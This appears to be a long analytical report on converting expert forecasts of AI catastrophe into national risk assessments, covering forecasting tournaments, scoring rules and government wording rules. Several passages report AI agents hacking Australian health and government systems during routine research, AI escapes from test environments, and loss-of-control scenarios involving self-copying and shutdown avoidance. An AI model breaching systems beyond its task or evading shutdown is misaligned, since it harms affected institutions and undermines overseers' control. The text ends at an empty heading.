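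A fairer test would start with an AI scenario as specific as the pandemic one, such as a rogue system that disables hospital records across Australia for two weeks. The panel would estimate how likely that scenario is and how many people it would kill, then do the same for a flood and a pandemic. If the panel's flood figures were ten times higher than those from flood records, officials would have good reason to doubt its AI figures too.

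### From the world to one country

Most expert estimates of AI catastrophe concern the whole world. To apply them to one country, officials need to ask whether the event would reach it and whether its defences would hold. For an event that starts abroad, the calculation is

chance of national disaster = chance of the event × chance it reaches the country × chance that defences fail.

Multiplying invented figures of 10%, 50% and 40% gives 2%. The last two figures are each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Officials would then add the risk of disasters that begin within the country, such as an attack by a local criminal using an AI model.

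The second figure depends largely on exposure. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all run the same company's agents could suffer badly from one fault. Keeping older systems working would reduce this exposure. Spreading contracts among several suppliers would also reduce it, if their models don't share the fault.

Dependence on foreign developers makes prevention harder. The Irish Times' *AI agents are hacking government agencies. It's 'really scary' for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in June 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Australia's public health service and three other agencies during what should have been routine research. The hacks became public only in September. Australia could not have tested the agents or switched them off before they arrived, because an American company was running them. The ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than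 a single* notes that Australia has limited regulatory influence because it isn't a major AI producer. British officials face a similar problem, and the UK government lists the dominance of global technology companies as a separate chronic risk.

Domestic defences affect the third figure, and they are the part a small country can most easily change. It can't decide how carefully a Californian company trains its models, but it can make sure that nurses can work from paper records.

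Some outcomes, such as human extinction caused by AI, would affect every country, so their national probability equals their global probability. Multiplying that probability by a country's share of the world's population would be a mistake. That share can help estimate the severity for that country, though, if the harm is spread evenly.

The MIT panel's examples of catastrophe reach different levels of the national scale when converted to Australian deaths and financial losses. Australia has about 0.34% of the world's people, so an even share of a million deaths would be around 3,400, well inside the top category. It has about 1.6% of the world economy, so an even share of a $100 billion loss would be $1.6 billion, or roughly A$2.5 billion, which is one level lower. But if all the deaths happened in one distant country, Australia might have none.

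### "4,000 times riskier"

Ratios can make weak estimates look precise. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians in a University of Queensland survey expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year. Noetel writes that, according to expert forecasters, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

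Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year. This figure is an average over possible futures, in most of which no catastrophe happens. Over about 75 years, it adds up to 45 million deaths. Noetel cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. At 2%, a catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people on average, more than a quarter of humanity, to produce that total.

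A different assumption about severity changes the ratio a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive, or roughly 800 million. If every catastrophe killed exactly that many, a 2% chance would mean about 213,000 deaths a year, around 1,400 times the aviation figure. A 12% chance would make the ratio about 8,500. The ratio is proportional to the forecast probability, so if the true chance is a tenth of the estimate, the ratio is ten times too high.

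The ratio also leaves out timing. Noetel describes this as the risk Australians currently face, but the forecasts run to 2100, and most of the danger could be decades away. The deaths on both sides of the ratio are also worldwide, so it doesn't measure a risk specific to Australia.

What people say they expect may differ from what they would accept. In the same survey, half of respondents refused to accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The other half did not refuse, although a 1% chance of losing 800 million people means an average of eight million deaths, as many as aviation would cause in over 50,000 years. Many people's tolerance for risk evidently depends on what they get in return, and no single safety standard can capture that.

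The claim that experts think AI is much riskier than aviation is still well supported, but the figure of 4,000 is not. Assuming a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the two risks would be equal only if the chance of one by 2100 were about 1 in 70,000. Almost every expert estimate is far higher.

The same forecasts would look much less alarming in a risk register. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 2% chance becomes about 0.13% over five years, and a 12% chance becomes about 0.85%. On the British scale, these score 1 and 2 for likelihood, with an impact score of 5 in both cases. Using the same forecast, a campaigner could describe the risk as 4,000 times that of flying and an official could call it very unlikely.

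### Two American approaches

RAND's 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, which Congress required, compared AI with five other hazards. Scientists can use craters and evidence of old eruptions to estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt. AI has no such record, and RAND did not settle on a probability of its own. It expected the risk from AI to grow over the following decade and stressed that AI could make other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war and pandemics.

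This was consistent with the law, which requires estimates for each threat only where they are feasible and credible. It also resembles the British approach of examining how AI worsens other risks. Omitting a number is better than inventing one, but without it officials can't say whether AI deserves more money than pandemic preparedness. They could still ask which measures would help against both AI risks and pandemics.

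Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, graded how serious a loss of control over AI would be. They charted 12 scenarios from published research by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop, using economic cost as a stand-in for both. They call a loss of control a "deviation" if it falls below the economic threshold for a national-level event in the US Strategic National Risk Assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is more damaging and difficult to contain, but containment is still possible. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

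The scheme would help officials describe the incidents of 2026 without exaggerating or dismissing them. Unless the costs turn out to be very high, the intrusion into Australia's health service would be a deviation. But the bounded category is too broad for a national rating, because it runs from an event just above the threshold to one that kills most of humanity. Stix and colleagues also leave out scenarios in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI, because these are so uncertain.

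They give no likelihoods for the scenarios, although they argue that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. A risk register needs a probability over a set period, so "eventually" can't be scored. The threshold would also need adjusting for other countries, since a loss the American economy could absorb might be a national emergency in New Zealand.

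## Checking expert forecasts against outcomes

Officials who put an expert's probability into a risk rating would like to know how good that expert's earlier forecasts were. The most common measure is the Brier score. For each question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new model by June. She scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Averaged over many questions, the score rewards people who are calibrated, meaning that the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and who are also willing to move away from 50%.

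Checking forecasts against outcomes works badly for catastrophes. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to help today's ministers, and a correct forecast of extinction would leave no one to score it. Shorter deadlines don't help much either. If one expert gives a 1% chance of disaster next year, another gives 0.01%, and nothing happens, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001, even though the first expert thinks the danger is a hundred times greater. Forecasts of 80% and 80.03% for an event that happens differ by roughly the same amount.

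Researchers therefore test forecasters on questions that will have answers within a few years, much as Cooke's method uses seed questions. This helps only if people who are good at near-term questions are also good at forecasting catastrophes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test that link in a tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The institute's research director describes the four stages in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged the teams so that the two groups could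 argue with each other, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their answers at every stage and had to explain them.

The institute gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about the years after 2030, it also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for questions that are hard to score objectively. It gives people a reason to make an effort now, but it measures how well they predict the other forecasters' answers, which may all be wrong.

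Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts in the table. "Catastrophe" means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it reduces the population below 5,000.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
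| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate for catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is eight times as high. But only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters.

The experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more fearful about everything. The two groups' timelines for advanced AI were also fairly close, with the experts expecting it by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed much more about its effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

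Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. The format may also have contributed. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the arguments by then. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

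Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He added that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups.

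Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

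### How the near-term forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four about what AI systems could do. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
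| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% forecast has a score of 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

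*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which forecasters also underestimated scores on MATH and similar tests. Machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters continued to guess too low.

On climate technology, both experts and superforecasters expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore not reflect a better understanding of technology. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

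Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. This result supports neither the worried nor the unworried, so a government can't settle the argument about AI catastrophe by siding with whoever has the better short-term record. The test was fairly weak, because few of the 38 questions were about AI and luck strongly affects scores on so few questions.

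Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe, but the two forecasts are connected. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. If rapid progress has since made AGI by 2070 more likely, then by their own reasoning both groups should have raised their estimates of extinction risk, although the superforecasters' would still be far below the experts'.

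### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study over eight weeks, compared with 31 hours for the typical worried participant.

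The sceptics and the worried group discussed the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release.

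Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The researchers also asked participants to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR (an organisation that tests AI models) or a similar body finding that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet participants expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

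That small figure is an average over both possible answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave a positive finding a chance of only about 1%, but that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The escapes from test environments in 2026 are a step towards such a finding, but they don't amount to one by themselves, because leaving a test environment is easier than surviving outside it while people try to shut the system down.

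Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives much worse within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median worried participant.

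The two sides disagreed because they had different ideas of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried participants started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and results from the next few years are unlikely to refute either. Some sceptics thought that even a 1% risk was far too high, so the two sides may be closer on policy than one would expect from their probabilities.

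### The 2026 surveys

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The first results, published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), showed that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a median also leaves out.

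The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of major risks, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. Multiplying the figures gives a chance by 2031 of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

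An event that killed 50 people would score only 3 out of 5 for impact on the British scale, and it could happen in any country. A question about such an event is still useful, because it concerns real harm and the panel may learn the answer within a few years.

The institute asked for separate forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, one assuming slow AI progress and one assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

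| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so quoting it without that condition misstates the forecast. The rapid-progress figure for 2100 is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but the panels and questions differ, so the similarity doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same.

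The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of an earlier survey, conducted in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

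Experts in that survey forecast METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Most of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had therefore happened within three weeks.

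### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results from late 2024 to mid-2025, when the professionals led every quarter, by as much as 20 points per question. Several papers that had claimed AI could beat superforecasters tested it on questions that were already settled, so it may have seen the answers.

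In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. The institute's panel had expected this to take longer. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster had predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

Critics dispute the comparison between human and machine forecasters. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the human scores date from 2024. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current market price, and found that no human or machine reliably did better than that price. A forecaster could therefore score well by copying it. No market has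 a useful price for extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

Whoever is right about ForecastBench, forecasting contests like it use questions that resolve quickly, and most of those questions have many precedents. Questions about AI catastrophe have neither quick resolutions nor many precedents, so for now an AI system's forecast on them deserves no more trust than a superforecaster's.

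### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed Britain's 2023 discussion paper, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates altogether. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) starts from the idea that a government must be able to justify its decisions to the people they burden. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three are missing here.

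An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have proposed the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither provides much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes substitute for a record of outcomes. For asteroids, scientists can use physics and the record of small impacts to work out the risk from large ones. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, because the outcome depends on inventions and political decisions that haven't been made. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the risk estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

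They argue that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, an observer would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead on the Brier score, and about 100 million on the logarithmic score, another common measure.

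That goes too far. Their forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions hide most of the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough to tell them apart with the Brier score, including about 800 on events with a true probability below 1%. No human panel would answer that many, but an AI system could. The harder problem is that the test would have to use events with known outcomes, such as floods and bank failures, and a forecaster who judges those well might still forecast AI risks very poorly. The lack of a reference class therefore also weakens the track record as evidence.

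Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it infinitely penalizes anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster does better to err upwards. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that if governments use any of these numbers, they should prefer the forecasting specialists' to the AI experts'. Later evidence counts against this, because the specialists did worse than the AI experts on the AI questions with known answers.

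### The best replies

Hickman, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asks by how much, which is a fair question because their claim has no reference class or track record either. They could answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom carries the burden of proof, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make their forecast more reliable.

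Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which they give a 1% chance. Those figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the stated figure. Hickman doesn't mention the mistake, but it supports the argument for using numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person had said "negligible" and "more worrying".

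Hickman's other main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news reports contradicted each other. The invasion began on 24 February. The example is a good argument for tracking a probability over time, but these forecasters knew that troops were massing on the border, and they had many earlier wars to compare it with. Their forecasts don't show that they could tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

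Narayanan and Kapoor are right on that narrower point. The tournament, its follow-up and the 2026 surveys have given no reason to trust any particular probability of extinction, so a government that needs a reliable one to justify a costly law doesn't have it. That doesn't settle whether the government should act anyway. Their case is weaker for events such as an AI accident that kills 50 people, because these are closer to things that have already happened. They also accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

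### Interviews that give no numbers

An interview study that leaves out percentages avoids only part of this criticism. An interviewee who calls loss of control "a serious possibility" has no more past cases or theory to rely on than one who says 10%. The vaguer answer also can't be scored, because no outcome would prove it wrong. The worry about who chooses to work on AI risk applies at least as much to 20 hand-picked interviewees as to participants in a forecasting tournament.

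The objection about false precision does not apply to interviews, and interviews are better than surveys at supplying the explanations that Narayanan and Kapoor want. The remaining criticism applies in full when an engineer or a biologist says how likely a national catastrophe is, but not when the engineer describes something she saw or the biologist uses tested theory to explain why a route to a pathogen would fail.

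Interviewers can easily adopt two of the forecasters' practices. They can ask each expert for a few predictions that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether an AI-enabled attack will close a hospital in the country, and keep the answers on file. They can also ask what could happen by 2030 that would change the expert's mind. In the 2023 study, the sceptics mostly named real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or new lethal technologies, while the worried participants mostly named progress in controlling AI. Officials can use such answers to decide which incidents and test results to watch for.

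## Stating confidence and passing review in a government report

Experts can word a prediction however they like, but an official who repeats it in a government report may have to follow rules on how to state it. The table lists five sets of rules that are likely to apply to an assessment of AI risk.

| Rules | Who follows them | Force | What they mean for expert testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Intelligence Community Directive 203 | Analysts in US intelligence agencies | Binding inside those agencies | Describe how good the source is, and separate what the source reported from what the analyst infers |
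| UK probability yardstick | British intelligence assessment staff | Professional standard, not law | Use set phrases for set ranges of probability |
| US government auditing standards | The Government Accountability Office, federal inspectors general and some other auditors | Binding on their audits | State whether results from a sample apply to the wider group |
| UK Aqua Book | Civil servants who produce or commission analysis | Guidance | Check the work in proportion to what depends on it, and report uncertainty |
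| US order on "Gold Standard Science" | Federal agencies | Binding until a president revokes it | Disclose methods, uncertainty and conflicts of interest |

The Director of National Intelligence reissued Directive 203 in 2015. It requires an analyst who relies on an AI engineer's account to tell readers how credible the engineer is, explain what makes the judgement uncertain, and consider other explanations of the same facts. The directive covers the State Department's intelligence bureau but not the weapons bureau that paid for Gladstone's report. Gladstone therefore did not have to follow the directive, but doing so would have made its report easier to judge.

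The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress and often interviews people it has picked for their knowledge. It usually calls such a sample "nongeneralizable", meaning that readers can't apply the results to people the auditors did not interview. Its reports often define words such as "some", for instance as three to five interviewees. Under the auditing standards, testimony is stronger evidence if the witness could speak freely, knew the matter directly and had no bias. Auditors must also ask the audited agency for its views and report them. A similar rule for AI assessments would let a company answer an accusation in the same document.

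The Treasury published the Aqua Book in 2015, after errors in officials' analysis had forced the government to cancel a competition to run trains on Britain's West Coast line. The book is guidance, but a separate government standard for analysis makes some points mandatory for departments. For interviews, the Aqua Book implies that someone outside the team should be able to trace each finding back to the transcripts, and that a finding used to support a new law needs more checking than one in a background note. COREQ and GRADE-CERQual can help with this, but they are research tools, not government rules.

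President Trump's "Gold Standard Science" order of May 2025 lists nine features of good science, including reproducibility, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. Interviews fit some of these awkwardly. For example, nobody can rerun a conversation, although a second team can code the same transcripts. Under another provision, which matters more for catastrophes, agencies should not rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent to the decision. Congress required the assessment of catastrophic risk, so the Department of Homeland Security can still study extreme cases. But an agency that wanted to regulate AI because of one such case would have to show why it was pertinent.

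The order gives outsiders no right to sue. Each agency handles alleged violations itself, under a senior appointee. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that this would let political appointees overrule research.

Many influential reports on AI risk come from charities, think tanks, companies and other organisations that these rules don't cover. An official who copies a sentence from one of these reports into a government assessment becomes responsible for making that sentence meet the rules.

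### Probability and analytic confidence

The British and American intelligence services both tie everyday phrases to ranges of probability, but they chose different ranges.

| UK phrase | UK range | Nearest US phrase | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
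| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The British scale deliberately leaves gaps between its probability ranges, because few judgements are precise enough to separate 36% from 39%. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one, so anyone who uses a finding from one country's report in the other's should change the wording to match the new scale.

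Both scales are poorly suited to catastrophes. "Remote chance" covers everything from one in 20 to one in a billion, a range that the British risk register splits into three likelihood scores. At higher probabilities, the official words can sound complacent. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, told a conference in India that he saw about a one-in-three chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity or derail civilisation. A one-in-three chance is "unlikely" on both scales. An assessor can avoid the problem by always printing the number beside the phrase.

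Turner also said that his figure was an intuitive assessment, not the output of a formal model. This remark concerns analytic confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. NDTV's headline, *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, gave the probability without the remark. It also left out the derailment of civilisation, so the one-in-three chance appeared to refer to extinction alone, and added a ten-year deadline that does not appear in NDTV Profit's account of the same session.

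Two estimates can give the same probability but warrant different levels of confidence, and a minister who sees only the probability would miss the difference. Suppose a river authority uses a century of records to put the chance of a serious flood in the next five years at 10%. A panel on AI also arrives at 10%, but only because its members find two theories equally plausible, one implying a 1% chance of disaster and the other 19%. A single good experiment could move the AI estimate to 1% or 19%, while another year of river records would hardly change the flood estimate.

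Under Directive 203, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because the combination can confuse readers. Some will take "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely, and others that it is likely but the evidence is thin. Two sentences remove the ambiguity: "An attack is likely. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one source."

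Ministers' statements often give neither the likelihood of an outcome nor the evidence behind the judgement. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs what the government's AI Security Institute thought about the pace of AI. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". "Could" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 60% one, and "not certain" is true of nearly every forecast. The institute may well have given ministers more detail, but the MPs had no way to tell how likely it thought this was, or whether it was relying on tests of models or on the opinions of its staff.

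### The Turing Institute's report

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, published a report on advanced AI on 23 September 2026. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* gives the report's title as *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward* and lists its five priority threats as cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI systems with the wrong goals, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse.

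Two of its phrases are tempting to reuse in a national assessment. In a passage that NDTV quotes, the institute sees a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems, which exceed human abilities in almost all important cognitive tasks, will emerge within five years. Qazinform quotes the other phrase, a "broad consensus regarding the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk" in the near and medium term.

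News coverage soon applied the first phrase to a different event. NDTV opened its story by reporting a realistic possibility that humans might lose control of superintelligent machines within five years. But in the passages NDTV quotes, the institute gives no date or probability for losing control. It argues that control "could disappear" if AI systems devise strategies that institutions can't evaluate and act faster than organisations can respond. K-News' *Люди могут потерять контроль над ИИ в ближайшие 5 лет* (2026), a Kyrgyz news story, also put loss of control within five years in its headline, but added that the researchers regard it as one possible course of events and not a precise forecast.

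It is unclear whether "realistic possibility" means 40–50% here. The institute is not an intelligence agency, so it can use the phrase in its ordinary sense, which is little more than "this could really happen". But it works closely with people who use the yardstick. George Williamson, who took over the institute in 2026, previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for British spies, according to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). A reader with that background would naturally take the phrase to mean 40–50%.

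The institute seems to have been using ordinary English in the second phrase, because intelligence analysts apply the yardstick to events, and a "possibility of risk" is not an event. If the words had their official meaning, the institute would be claiming that experts broadly agree on a 40–50% chance of catastrophe, about twice the highest average that the MIT-led panel gave to any single risk. The institute is very unlikely to have meant this. But if it used the phrase informally here, readers can't assume that it intended the official meaning in the other sentence.

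The exact reading would also make the superintelligence forecast bold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. A 40–50% chance of superintelligence by 2031 would make a harder milestone about as likely by a date 19 years earlier. The Turing researchers could still be right, since AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts forecast, but they would need to explain their reasoning. A percentage beside the phrase would have made their meaning clear.

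### What supports "broad consensus"

"Broad consensus" is a claim about how many experts hold a view, but NDTV, Qazinform and K-News describe no interviews, survey or literature review behind it. An official who wants to repeat it should look for one of these in the report's own account of its methods. Without one, the phrase counts only as a staff judgement. Staff at a national institute may judge expert opinion very well, but their judgement doesn't show how many experts agree.

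Existing surveys support a weaker statement. Most security professionals in a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology put the chance of loss of control within ten years at 10% or more. Far fewer put the chance of catastrophe that high, even by 2050.

The MIT-led study may not be better support, even though its panel gave most of the risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. A few very worried experts can pull up an average, so the average doesn't show how many of them agree. The panel also disagreed about what to worry about most. Only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, among their three greatest concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

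"Most experts surveyed do not rule out a catastrophe involving AI" would be a safe statement but a modest one, because an expert who puts the chance at one in a thousand hasn't ruled it out.

Other claims in the institute's report do not depend on consensus. Qazinform reports the institute's warning that existing AI systems already behave in risky ways, a claim that anyone with access to those systems can test. The institute also calls the AI "kill switch" a metaphor and not a proven engineering solution. A company could refute that by demonstrating one that works on a deployed system. An assessor could use both claims with more confidence than either of the phrases that made the news.

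Any assessment that cites the institute should say that it has a stake in the government agreeing with its findings, though this doesn't make them wrong. The government is its main funder and had demanded a change of direction, as Stan reports. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from UKRI, the public body that funds British research, called for significant change so that the institute could serve national resilience, security and defence. The institute's new plan was due in September 2026, the same month as the report on AI risks. In that report, the institute calls for research on security threats, and it intends to launch a major programme on the subject.

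### A consensus denied

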